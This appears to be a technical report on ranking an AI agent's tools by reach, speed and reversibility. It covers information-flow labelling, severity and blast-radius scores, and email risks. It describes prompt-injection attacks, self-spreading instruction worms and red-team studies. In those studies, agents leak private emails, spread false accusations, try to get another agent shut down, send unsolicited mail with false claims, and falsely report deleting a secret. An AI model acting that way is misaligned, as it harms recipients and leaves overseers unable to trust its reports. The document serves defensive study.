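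Tracing what reaches each tool is more precise than using an allow-list, which permits a fixed set of sites and refuses all others. Fetching a page from a public site is usually fine, but not if the address contains confidential data. An allow-list has to either allow the site in both cases or block it in both.

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol, a current model, on 17 office-type tasks of their own and 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. They ran each task three times and compared Flowsh with a loose sandbox that allowed everything but asked a person about any call it could not guarantee to be safe.

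| | Loose sandbox | Flowsh |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals per completed office task | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Approvals per completed Terminal-Bench task | 9.7 | 0.4 |
| Office tasks completed, with an approver | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Terminal-Bench tasks completed, with an approver | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Office tasks completed, with nobody to approve | 94.1% | 58.8% |
| Terminal-Bench tasks completed, with nobody to approve | 77.9% | 61.8% |

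A person therefore had to give 5.8 times fewer approvals per office task and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench. Flowsh's requests were also better targeted. In 39 of 45 attack runs, its first request was about the attack itself.

In the attack test, the researchers let the attacker dictate everything the model did once the attacker's text reached it. With nobody available to approve actions, Flowsh still blocked all 40 attacks whose text reached the model, while all 51 succeeded in the loose sandbox. This is stronger evidence than a low attack success rate on a well-behaved model, because the protection doesn't rely on the model resisting injection.

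Flowsh made completed tasks take 17% to 34% longer. It also ends every background process when a command finishes, which accounted for 21 of its 86 failures on Terminal-Bench.

### Three classes of tool, and a rank that changes

Kolluri and colleagues divide tools into three classes according to the rule each must satisfy, and a ranking can start from the same division.

- Harmless tools always run. A calculator is one, and so is a tool that only reads the company's own calendar.
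- Egress tools send data to someone. They run if the context is trusted or if every recipient may read the data.
- Consequential tools run only in a trusted context.

None of the office assistant's six tools is always harmless. Fetching pages, sending email and posting to the team chat are egress, and paying invoices is consequential. The web-form tool can both send data and place orders, so the stricter rule has to apply. The code tool can be anything from harmless to consequential depending on the command, which is why Flowsh looks at effects. Even a single click can be hard to classify. In the browser tests, Kolluri and colleagues treated scrolling and opening a new tab as harmless, but only by assuming that an attacker could not change what those actions do on the sites involved.

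Whether a call will run depends on both the tool's class and what the agent has read. The next table applies the rules to the office assistant. The web page is public and untrusted. The confidential file is trusted, and only employees may read it. "Asks" means the software pauses the call until a person approves it.

| Call | Has read only the user's request | Has also read a web page | Has also read a confidential file | Has also read both |
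|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email a colleague | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Email an outsider | Runs | Runs | Runs | Asks |
| Fetch a page from an outside site | Runs | Runs | Runs | Asks |
| Post to the chat with two contractors in it | Runs | Runs | Runs | Asks |
| Place an order by web form | Runs | Asks | Runs | Asks |
| Pay an invoice | Runs | Asks | Runs | Asks |

Payments become risky as soon as the agent reads anything a stranger could have written. Email to outsiders becomes risky only when the agent has both untrusted text and confidential data, because a stranger could then direct it to send that data out. An operator should therefore rank the same email tool much higher when both are present than when either is missing.

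Flowsh showed the same pattern. With nobody available to give approval, it completed all 18 office runs that used only trusted data and all 6 that used untrusted but public data. It completed only 6 of the 27 that involved both untrusted and confidential data.

If the agent's software tracks labels, the ranking can change during a session, and approvals can start when the agent opens its first outside web page. Most operators will have to produce one fixed order, which they should base on the worst column the agent can reach. For an assistant that can browse the open web and read company files, that is the last column. Operators can also keep the agent from reaching that column, for example by using one assistant to browse and another to read confidential files. Tools in the harmless class also affect the ranking. Reading an inbox changes nothing outside, but it can move every other tool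 into a worse column.

### Wrong labels

Every guarantee so far assumes that the labels are right. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, although somebody may have shared it more widely. They also mention that a system might relabel a document as trusted after an injection detector passes it, which would bring back the uncertainty that labels are meant to remove. Flowsh gives everything from one website the same label, so a company's own code on GitHub gets the same label as a stranger's comment there. FIDES and Prudentia also assume that tool descriptions are accurate, although some are wrong.

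One alternative is to label data by where it came from. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that labels each sensitive record with its owner's name. A check outside the agent's model then covers every attempt to write or share data, even if the model sees no privacy issue. Across eight attacks, between 0% and 3.3% of protected items leaked. The agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best defence that relies on instructions to the model. Because a paraphrase may share no words with the original, the defence still needs a separate model call to judge whether a draft gives away a protected record, and that judgement can be wrong.

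An agent can also reveal information simply by acting, and labels can miss this. Denning distinguished explicit flows, in which a program copies data, from implicit ones, in which the data determines what the program does. Suppose the assistant emails a supplier only if a confidential budget has money left. Even if the email contains nothing secret, its arrival reveals that there is money left. FIDES does not track implicit flows. Costa and colleagues argue that blocking them all would mean banning nearly every externally visible action once the agent has read anything confidential. SPA tracks them by making every step inside an "if" at least as restricted as the condition, so it has to reject more plans.

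### Too many refusals

Combining labels can only make them more restrictive, so in a long session without hidden variables or a person to vouch for anything, an agent that reads widely will eventually need approval for nearly every call that sends data out or has serious consequences. Some refusals are unnecessary. For example, Flowsh counts a file as read as soon as a command opens it, even if the command never uses the contents. If a command opens a confidential file at the end, Flowsh also restricts the files that the command wrote earlier.

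Frequent interruptions can also make the ranking less reliable. An operator who finds the checks unbearable may mark more sources as trusted until the interruptions stop. The written ranking will look the same, but unchecked text may then cause the email tool to send confidential data.

### Harm that starts from a trusted request

In the column where the agent has read only a confidential file, every call runs because egress calls are allowed if they satisfy either rule. This does almost nothing to prevent errors or recklessness. If the assistant picks the wrong Maria from the contact list, the file still goes out because the context is trusted. It also goes out if an employee with bad intentions asks for it. FIDES and Prudentia both treat the user as trusted, and Kolluri and colleagues state that labels can replace human approval as a defence against attacks but not against a model's own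 mistakes.

An operator can close part of this gap by removing the exception for trusted contexts, so that sending confidential data to anyone outside its list of readers always requires approval. Kim and colleagues suggest this for harm that comes from the model itself, and expect it to cause more interruptions. It would catch a file being sent to the wrong Maria if she isn't on its list of readers, but not a payment of ten times the right amount to the right supplier, because neither rule depends on the amount.

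### After delivery

The labels don't restrict what happens to data after it reaches a recipient. B and C may both read the summary, but once B has it in an ordinary mailbox, nothing prevents B from forwarding it to D. The rules also don't account for how many people a message reaches or how quickly. They allow the assistant to send a public announcement to one customer or to all 5,000, even if it contains a wrong price.

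## Measuring how far, how fast and how reversibly an effect spreads

A few properties of the channel determine whether a wrong price reaches one customer or 5,000. The operator can record them on a score sheet, with five values for every channel.

| Value | What to record | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Parties per call | The most people or systems that one call can touch | Recipient limits, group sizes, membership lists |
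| Calls per hour | The fastest rate that the current settings allow | Rate limits, or a timed run on a test account |
| Time to first effect | The delay between the call and the first change that somebody else can see | A timed test |
| Recall window | How long the operator can still undo or withdraw the effect | The service's documentation, then a test |
| Onward spread (m) | The average number of further parties to whom each affected party passes the effect | Forwarding records, or a map of which systems use which |

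The sheet omits detection delay, the time between the first external effect and someone noticing it, because the delay depends on who is watching. Operators use logs and past incidents to measure it separately.

### Filling in the sheet

The operator can get the number of parties per call from the tool's settings. A payment usually has one payee, but a chat post reaches every member of the channel, and an email to a mailing list reaches everyone on the list, even though the list is a single address. The operator should record the largest number the tool allows, not the usual one. If a web form can publish to the open internet, "public" is more accurate than an invented number.

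The value for calls per hour is the lowest limit that applies. If the mail service accepts 500 messages an hour but the host software allows the agent only 120 calls, the value is 120. If nobody has set a limit, the operator can run the agent at full speed against a test account and count the calls. This value is the easiest to improve, because the operator can lower it by changing one setting.

The operator measures the time to first effect by making a call and watching a second account until the result appears. A chat post may take a second, while a scheduled payment may take until the next morning. A long delay gives the operator time to cancel the call before it affects anyone.

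Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so a single test can mislead. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) measures how much a change to an agent alters its results on 50 airline tasks. Three changes scored between 0.24 and 0.28, but comparing two runs of the unchanged agent gave 0.08, about a third of the lowest of those scores. An operator who estimates any of the five values from an agent's behaviour needs the same kind of baseline.

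Onward spread (m) is the hardest value to estimate. For messages, the operator can estimate it from what happened to earlier ones. If 50 people received an announcement and ten of them each forwarded it to one other person, m is about 0.2. Automatic forwarding rules and other agents that read the message and act on it also count.

When the affected parties are systems, a map of their connections is better than an average for predicting spread. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) simulates 17 agents at a financial institution, some of which use the output of others. When the agent that executes trades fails, the failure passes to two agents, then to three that depend on those two, then to one more, and then stops. An operator who looked only at the first step would set m at 2 and predict unlimited spread, but the map shows that the failure reaches only six other agents. The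 paper's rule counts every downstream agent as affected, whether or not the bad output harmed it, and covers only declared connections, so six is the maximum for those connections.

### When the recall window closes

Some effects have no recall window. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly:

1. There is a complete record of the earlier state.
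2. Whoever made the change can write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

Tool calls can be sorted into five classes, from R0, for calls that only read, to R4. R1 requires exact restoration, and R2 allows a small difference that the owner accepts. Deliberately sending a message to an outsider is always R4, even if the sender can delete the stored copy, because the outsider may already have read it.

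Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. Of the 203 tools that do more than read, they put 115 in R4. These are shaky judgements. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft. Another 67 were higher and six were lower, partly because the review used different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. A second review of reversibility will therefore often differ from the first, usually by rating effects as harder to reverse.

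Testing gives firmer answers. In one experiment, a program edited a file, a second writer changed it, and the researchers then restored the saved copy. This brought back the original text but erased the second writer's work. Merging the versions kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. Similarly, in a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row somebody had since added, and the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent touched it.

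A recall window can therefore close well before the service's own deadline, because it closes when an outsider reads the message or a colleague builds on the change. The operator should record whichever happens first. Repairing the agent does not reopen the window. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* notes that restoring an agent's old tool definitions takes only a simple write, but does not undo the calls the agent has already made.

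The right entry may also depend on what the agent has read. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, through several approval rules. They could match 29 successful attacks to a particular action. A rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have asked for approval before 18 of those actions. A stricter rule covered all 29. Once the agent had read something, it assigned R4 to any call that could send data out, unless the destination was on an allow-list. It covered the other 11 because it treated web fetches as a way for data to leave. In 1,209 harmless runs, the stricter rule needed 1,904 approvals, nine more than the simpler one. So once the agent holds anything confidential, the recall window for a page fetch is effectively zero.

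### From five values to a number of people

A little arithmetic turns the sheet into an estimate of reach. The formulas and figures here are a simple illustration, not a published standard.

direct reach = parties per call × calls per hour × hours until someone stops the agent

Suppose an agent sends 120 emails an hour, each to a different person, and somebody stops it after half an hour. It has reached 1 × 120 × 0.5 = 60 people.

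Some of those people will pass the message on. If each affected person passes it to m others, the original 60 pass it to 60m people, who pass it to 60m² more, and so on. As long as m is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the sum settles on a fixed figure:

total reach = direct reach ÷ (1 − m)

| Onward spread (m) | Total reach from 60 emails |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 120 |
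| 0.9 | 600 |
| 0.95 | 1,200 |
| 1 or more | No fixed limit |

At m = 1 every round adds another 60 people, and above 1 the rounds keep growing.

A small error in m hardly matters at the top of the table, where a true value of 0.1 instead of 0.2 lowers the total only from 75 to 67. The same error matters much more when m is near 1, where an increase from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total. Nobody can estimate forwarding that precisely, so for a channel with m near 1 the operator should write down a range and use the upper end.

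Stopping the agent ends only the direct spread. At m = 0.9, 540 of the 600 people hear the news from someone other than the agent, many of them after it has been switched off. All of that indirect spread starts with the 60 people the agent told itself, so stopping the agent in half the time would still halve the total.

The other two values on the sheet reduce the count. Suppose the mail service lets a sender withdraw a message for five minutes, and the operator withdraws everything possible at the moment of stopping the agent. The last ten emails then drop out and the direct reach is 50. Holding each email for five minutes before sending gives the same figure, and is more dependable because nobody can have read a message that has not left. With both in place:

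lasting direct reach = parties per call × calls per hour × (hours until stopped − time to first effect − recall window)

If the expression in brackets is negative, the lasting reach is zero. In this example, the operator could undo all the damage with a one-hour recall window but almost none with a ten-second window. The operator therefore has to compare the recall window with the detection delay, because even a long window doesn't help if it closes before anyone checks the channel.

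### Where the arithmetic fails

The formula counts contacts, so it can count the same person more than once. Sixty emails to the same 20 colleagues reach only 20 people. Colleagues also tend to forward messages to each other, so much of the onward spread inside a company goes to people who already have the message.

Population size also limits spread. A message that can circulate only among a firm's 200 employees cannot reach 600 people, whatever m is. Spread slows as fewer people are left to tell and when the company sends a correction, so the m that an operator measures on the first day will usually be too high for the third.

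An average can also hide how the spread happens. Suppose one recipient in a hundred posts the message to a list of 90 people and the rest ignore it. The average is 0.9 new recipients for each existing one, the same as if nine in ten had each told one friend. But if the message starts with 60 recipients, there is a 55% chance that none of them posts it and it stops there. Otherwise it reaches at least 150 people. The expected total of 600 describes neither outcome well. For channels like this, the operator should note the largest audience that a single recipient could bring in.

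The score sheet's most serious omission is harm. Sending a newsletter twice to sixty people wastes a few seconds of each person's time, but sending the salary file to one person may do lasting damage. Multiplying reach by harm would give a better measure, but harm depends on the content of the call, which the score sheet leaves out. Several published scales try to include harm.

### A severity scale with three tests

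*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, July 2026) proposes grading an attack on an agent by the worst thing the agent did. Most benchmarks record only whether the attack succeeded, so saving an attacker's note in a private file counts the same as giving the attacker access to a confidential document.

To place each harmful action on the scale, a program checks, in order, whether the action gave somebody new access or powers, whether it reached another party, and whether anyone can reverse it. The run gets the level of its worst action.

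| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L0 | No harmful effect |
| L1 | The agent tried, but a control blocked it |
| L2 | A reversible effect on the user alone |
| L3 | An irreversible effect on the user alone |
| L4 | An effect on another party, an outside address or shared data |
| L5 | New access or powers for somebody |
| L6 | A chain of completed actions that get more severe |

An L6 chain might send a document to an outsider and then delete the record of sending it.

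Owiredu-Ashley scored 410 runs by four models in AgentDojo's office environment. In the runs without a defence, only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, took harmful actions. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often today's agents fall for such attacks, but they are useful for showing what the older way of counting missed.

One defence removed dangerous tools, including email, from the agent's menu. Measured attack success fell from 40% to 0% over 55 runs. But in one run, the agent created a calendar event called "Important message!" and invited the attacker's outside address. The benchmark checked only for an email to that address, so it counted the run as a successful defence. The run rated L4 on the severity scale, the same as the email would have. Listing the ways information can leave the system, grouped by effect, should reveal this substitution in advance.

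Another defence marked untrusted text so the model could recognise it. It lowered GPT-4o mini's measured attack success rate from 48% to 40%, but the number of runs at L5 or L6 rose from one to three out of 50. Owiredu-Ashley interprets this as fewer successful attacks with more severe effects. A difference of two runs could easily be due to chance.

The program requires the attacker's goal as an input, which an operator reading ordinary logs may not know. Owiredu-Ashley therefore gave plain descriptions of 188 runs to three AI judges, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which matched the program's level in 90%, 86% and 97% of cases. But all three scored every L6 chain as L4, because they detected that something had gone to an outsider but not that the next step made it worse. The study included only three such chains, so this error needs more testing, but it is a reason not to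 rely on a model alone to read the logs.

Each tool also gets a rating in advance, based on the highest level it can reach on the scale. Sending an email is L3 or L4 depending on the recipient, creating a calendar event is L2 or L4, deleting a file is L3 and sharing one is L5. File ratings depend on the storage, because some changes would be reversible on a drive that keeps old versions. Tools that only read get L0, which is reasonable for searching one's own mailbox but would be wrong for the office assistant's page-fetching tool, because that tool can send data out.

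L4 is too broad for a ranking by spread. It includes a note to one outsider and an announcement to 5,000, as well as a calendar invitation that the sender can cancel and an email that nobody can take back. Sharing a file with one person ranks above all of these. The levels work well for quickly sorting what an agent did, but the operator still needs the score sheet to rank actions within a level.

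### Scales that give a number

Numerical scores can distinguish between cases that share a level. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, introduces a benchmark called DamageFlow and a Blast Radius Score. Blast radius means everything that one mistaken or hijacked action can damage before a new permission is needed. The score's four components are the sensitivity of the resource, the impact of the action, its propagation and the cost of recovery. It counts the changes the agent's tools made, regardless of how the agent explained them.

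In a pilot with 80 scenarios, two agents with the same attack success rate of 20% differed 89-fold in their Blast Radius Scores. This strongly supports measuring damage as well as success. The ratio depends on how the score weights and combines its components, so it doesn't mean that one agent harmed 89 times as many people. Only the abstract appears to be public, and it doesn't give the weights. Until the full paper is available, operators can use the four components but can't calculate the score.

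Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives a complete formula. Each resource gets three ratings between 0 and 1, for how many people and systems it affects, how irreversible the effect is and how sensitive the data is:

blast score = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

An email to an outsider has a scope of 0.7, an irreversibility of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.5, so its score is 0.28 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.78. A production database scores 0.88, a customer's personal record 0.72, a shared team document 0.40 and a user's calendar entry 0.14. Muruaga offers the scores as illustrations and the weights as defaults.

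The calendar tool's score of 0.14 can mislead because it assumes that an entry affects one user and is easy to restore. In Owiredu-Ashley's test, the agent used the calendar to send a message to an outsider, which should score about as high as an email under the same formula. An operator who relied on the 0.14 score would have placed almost no safeguards on messages sent this way.

Another way to combine reach and reversibility is to multiply them. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) does this for agents that repair failing servers:

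confidence = 1 − (blast radius ÷ largest blast radius among the options) × (1 − reversibility)

The agent may act alone if the result is at least 0.6. Otherwise, a person reviews the action. The reversibility values come from 30 hand-labelled recovery records and range from 0.90 for rolling back a configuration to 0.10 for a restart. Multiplying is sensible because it lets a fully reversible action pass however far it reaches, and also an irreversible action that touches almost nothing.

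Dividing by the largest option's blast radius is less sensible. A restart with 40% of the largest blast radius scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64 and runs unattended. If the larger option is removed from the list, the same restart becomes the largest and scores 0.10, even though its effects haven't changed. A ranking of tools should use fixed units, such as people reached, so that adding or removing one tool doesn't alter the scores of the rest.

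### What CVSS records about other systems

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the usual way to rate software flaws, on a scale from 0 to 10. Security staff already know it, so an operator may want to use it for an agent's tools. FIRST, the non-profit organisation that owns CVSS, specifies version 4.0 in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023).

CVSS version 4.0 also scores effects on systems beyond the flawed one, which it calls "subsequent systems". It rates their loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each as high, low or none. These ratings help show whether damage spreads, but they don't reflect how many systems are affected, so one affected system and a thousand can get the same rating. FIRST lists the number of customers affected among the factors that CVSS leaves out.

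CVSS also has fields that resemble onward spread and the recall window. "Automatable" records whether an attacker can automate the attack across many targets, as with a flaw that a worm could exploit. "Recovery" records whether the system's services come back by themselves, need a person's help or are lost. Both fields are supplemental, and FIRST states that supplemental fields don't change the score, so a flaw that spreads by itself can have the same score as one that doesn't.

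CVSS scores also depend on which version of the scoring system is used. INCIBE's *CVSS V4.0*, a guide from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the same flaw in the programming platform Node.js at 7.3 (high severity) under version 3.1 and 5.4 (medium) under version 4.0.

Under CVSS, anyone who publishes a score must also publish the string of ratings behind it, so that others can see how the score was derived. An operator who combines five values into one should likewise keep the five next to it.

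The table compares what the scales include.

| Source | How far | How fast | How reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owiredu-Ashley | Whether the effect reaches anyone else | Not scored | Yes or no, for effects on the user alone |
| *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* | Propagation | Not a component | Recovery cost |
| Muruaga | People and systems affected, from 0 to 1 | Not scored | From 0 to 1 |
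| *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* | Simulated blast radius | Not scored | From 0 to 1, by type of action |
| FIRST | High, low or none for other systems | Not scored | Noted outside the score |
| Waghmare and Sufi | Whether outsiders receive it | Not scored | Five classes |

None of these assessments scores speed. A tool limited to one call an hour gets the same rating as one that can make a thousand, although the second could reach a thousand times as many people in the same time. Calls per hour and time to first effect are therefore the values an operator is least likely to find in an existing assessment.

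### Why adding up tools misleads

Once every tool has a number, it is natural to add the numbers up to see how dangerous the agent is. Narayanan and Nagaraj show what can go wrong. They give each tool a weight:

- 0.5 if it reads internal data
- 1 if it reads from an outside service
- 2.5 if it writes something reversible
- 5 if it writes something irreversible

One of the 17 agents indexes documents with 60 tools that only read internal data. Its tools' scores add up to 30, the same total as six tools for wire transfers. Impact and autonomy add only 2, for a total of 32. This method would rank it eighth of the 17 agents, ahead of the one that values collateral.

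To correct this, they cap the total for tools at 20 and weight it at 0.4, against 0.6 for impact and autonomy. The indexing agent then scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2 and falls to eleventh, in the lowest of three tiers. They prove that tools alone, however many, cannot lift an agent out of that tier.

The tool score is capped at 20. Four irreversible tools reach the cap, and so do 40 tools that only read internal data, so the two sets get the same score. Adding a fifth irreversible tool, such as another way to move money, doesn't raise it. The agent's impact rating is supposed to make up for this, but somebody has to assign that rating by judgement.

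Adding across tools also counts the same reach more than once. The office assistant has five tools that can get a message to an outsider, but that does not make the customer list five times as long. For an effect that several tools share, the operator should look at the worst single route and then check whether the tools can run at the same time. If they can, their calls per hour add up. Combining the five values into one ranking is a separate step.

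### A budget that each action uses up

All the estimates of direct reach depend on how long the agent runs before someone stops it, which is the figure an operator controls least. Muruaga's scheme avoids this problem by giving the agent a fixed allowance. Each action uses up part of it according to the action's blast score, and software outside the model refuses any action that would use more than remains.

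Suppose a session starts with an allowance of 2, a figure chosen only for illustration. Two emails to outsiders use 1.56 and leave 0.44. The agent can still edit a shared team document, which uses 0.40, but it cannot send a third email. This limit applies no matter how long anyone takes to notice the emails.

An agent cannot restore its allowance by delegating a task to another agent. Whatever the first agent has used counts against the second, whose ceiling can be no higher than the first's. Muruaga suggests reducing the ceiling to 70% of its previous value at each delegation. If the first agent sends one email and then delegates, the second has a ceiling of 1.4 with 0.78 already used. The remaining 0.62 is enough for the document but not for an email. Muruaga proves that what an agent can still affect never grows along a chain of delegations.

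The proof holds even if the blast scores are wrong, provided they are the same for every agent in the chain. Wrong scores only make the limit looser or tighter than the operator intended. If each call to the calendar tool uses 0.14 of the allowance, an allowance of 2 permits 14 invitations to outsiders. Because the scope of an email is fixed at 0.7, a message to one person uses as much of the allowance as a message to a list of thousands, unless the operator deducts for each recipient.

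Muruaga's tests offer only modest evidence for the budget. In simulations with a fully hijacked model, the complete system cut successful data theft to 0% in all four AgentDojo environments, but mainly through a rule against combining certain actions, such as reading confidential data and then sending something outside. The direct evidence for budgets comes from small checks, such as one showing that the software refuses a third transfer when the limit is two. The limits also last for only one session. In one test, an attack that read data in one session and sent it in the next got through. To cap an agent's total reach, an operator has to carry the count over from one session to the next.

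## Email and messaging

Email is the easiest of the office assistant's six tools for reaching many strangers, since the assistant needs only their addresses. The team chat tool works in much the same way but reaches fewer people. Both also deliver other people's messages to the assistant, so a bad instruction can arrive through the same tool that the assistant then uses to act on it.

### Why messages travel far

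An agent can reach thousands of people with one call by emailing a mailing list, and delivery is almost immediate. On 25 December 2025, an AI agent sent an unsolicited thank-you email to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the case from the agent's public logs. The email is timestamped 10:43 in the agent's mailbox and 5:43 in Pike's, which is in another time zone, suggesting that it arrived within a minute. Pike's screenshot of the email was taken about four hours later, so by then it could no longer be withdrawn unread.

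The sender has almost no control over a message after delivery. Email has no general way to remove a message from another organisation's server. The "undo" button in many mail programs only delays sending by a few seconds, and recall features usually work only between colleagues on the same system.

An agent's report that it has deleted something is not reliable. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that agreed to delete an email containing a secret. It wiped the mail settings on its own machine and reported success, but its owner could still see the email in the provider's mailbox.

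### An inbox is also an entrance

Anyone who knows an agent's address can send it text. EchoLeak showed that this can be enough to extract data from an assistant that only answers questions. An agent that also sends mail can act on a stranger's text and forward that text to others.

Shapira and colleagues tested agents that had their own email accounts, a chat server and unrestricted command lines. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. They answered routine mail themselves and were supposed to refer suspicious messages to their owners. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

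One agent gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 emails, with senders and subjects, and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with that researcher. Another refused a direct request for a Social Security number but handed over the whole email that contained it, along with bank and medical details. The first agent also adopted rules that an outsider could change. Following them, it removed people from the chat server and emailed another agent to try to make that agent shut down. It also shared the rules with other agents without being asked.

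These cases show what can happen, but Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures and did not try to estimate how often they occur. They also gave the agents much looser permissions than a careful employer would.

Krebs on Security (2026) quotes the researcher O'Reilly, who found hundreds of assistants' control servers exposed online. An intruder who took over an assistant completely could write to the owner's contacts under the owner's name and filter or change the messages the owner sees. The owner might then learn about the problem only from a recipient, which would delay detection.

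### Unwanted messages in bulk

The best-documented case comes from AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage. Each agent has a computer, an internet connection and a Google account, and the agents coordinate in a group chat. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky reports that four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of them containing false claims, to charities and games journalists over two weeks in late 2025. The project usually runs for four to five hours each weekday, so together the four agents tried to send about six to eight emails an hour.

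Only a few dozen of the emails reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. This protection disappears as agents improve. By December, Claude Opus 4.5 was finding real addresses. Given the goal of doing random acts of kindness, it emailed three well-known programmers in 29 minutes: Anders Hejlsberg, Guido van Rossum and Rob Pike.

The total for December is less certain. *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email*, published by It's FOSS, quotes an AI Village summary that mentions "hundreds of unsolicited emails" and complaints from van Rossum and another programmer, Dan Abramov. The logs Willison extracted confirm the three emails and show 59 messages in that agent's sent folder. Other agents were also sending mail, so "hundreds" is possible, but an operator should not use that figure as a measurement.

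After their main two-week test, Shapira and colleagues got an agent to send emails faster and more widely. A researcher posing as the agent's owner told it about an invented emergency, accused a named person of serious wrongdoing and asked it to spread the news as widely as possible. The agent emailed its full contact list and other recipients, and several of them asked about the message within minutes. It also tried to publish the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and failed only because its account was suspended for an unrelated reason.

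The third case involved no attacker. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave iMessage access to a personal agent built on OpenClaw, the open-source software that Shapira and colleagues also used. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) reports that the agent sent Boyd and his wife more than 500 messages and also wrote to other contacts. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) is the same report under another headline, and both rely on Boyd's account. Most of the activity was repetition rather than wider spread, since the 500 messages to the couple affected only two people.

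Agents were still writing to strangers in September 2026. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces an email whose sender introduced itself as an autonomous Claude agent with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. The sender said it had rules against borrowing its operator's identity, forging documents and claiming to be human, but it listed no rule against contacting strangers.

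### How often agents send the wrong thing

Simple addressing mistakes have become rare in the best models. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 models on 690 office tasks in a simulated workplace with an inbox of 500 emails. GPT-4 took harmful actions, such as emailing the wrong person, in 26% of tasks in 2024. Claude Fable 5 still did so in 1.9%, or about 13 tasks, and the worst model did so in 44%. The tasks have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen the answers in training.

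Agents are worse at judging what they should not send or do. *BARC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on 110 ordinary workplace tasks in which they have to find restrictions in company records or recognise unstated limits on sensitive information. The safest of four model configurations, GPT-6 Astra, broke a limit at least once in five attempts on 27.3% of the tasks. The benchmark covers more than email, so this is not an error rate for messages, but it shows why an operator shouldn't rank email low just because a model picks the right address.

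### Instructions that copy themselves

If an email assistant can be made to copy a stranger's instructions into its own messages, an assistant that receives those messages may do the same. In 2024, researchers demonstrated this with a system called Morris II. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes the test, which used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. The assistants could copy the instructions into new emails and add sensitive information. The researchers' detector caught every such message in the test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. The researchers worked in a controlled setting, so they showed that such spread is possible, but not that it was happening on public email.

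*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) found that the main limit on how fast instructions spread is how often agents check in, because an affected agent passes the instructions on at its next scheduled turn. The agents that Shapira and colleagues used check in every 30 minutes by default. At that interval, instructions would take up to two hours to pass through a chain of four agents, or about one hour on average if the agents check in at unrelated times. Checking in less often slows the spread but also delays legitimate replies.

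It is harder to say how far such instructions would spread. *AgentWorm* (2026) demonstrated self-copying between agents in an isolated test, but predicts slower spread and fewer successes elsewhere. Real channels carry a lot of other traffic, platforms may cut or filter messages, and some operators restrict what their agents can do. Models may also refuse. When a researcher in the *Agents of Chaos* study tried to get an agent to broadcast such instructions, the agent inspected them and declined.

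Onward spread between assistants on ordinary email has therefore not been measured. An operator can still count the other agents that read the assistant's messages. If there are none, this kind of spread stops at the first recipient.

### How often recipients act

A message does more damage if people believe it or do what it asks. The best recent evidence on this comes from conversations with chatbots.

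*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with professional fundraisers. After a text conversation, usually lasting about ten minutes, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by about 7 pence, compared with a conversation about something else. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

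AI's persuasive advantage may not carry over to email. In related experiments on political opinions, AI persuaded more people than elite debaters did, but it did no better than them when researchers limited its messages to human speed and length. The finding about accuracy is more worrying for email, because false claims were about as persuasive as true ones and participants were largely unable to tell them apart. The AI Village agents' invented endorsements might therefore have persuaded some readers.

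In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in everyday use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot. One version quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, this had shifted support for a specific proposal by an estimated 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21 points.

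One reason is that 40% of the people assigned to the quiet version never encountered the argument. Even with an adjustment for this, the quiet version affected opinion only about a fifth as much as the open conversation did. A passing remark seems to be much less persuasive than a sustained discussion.

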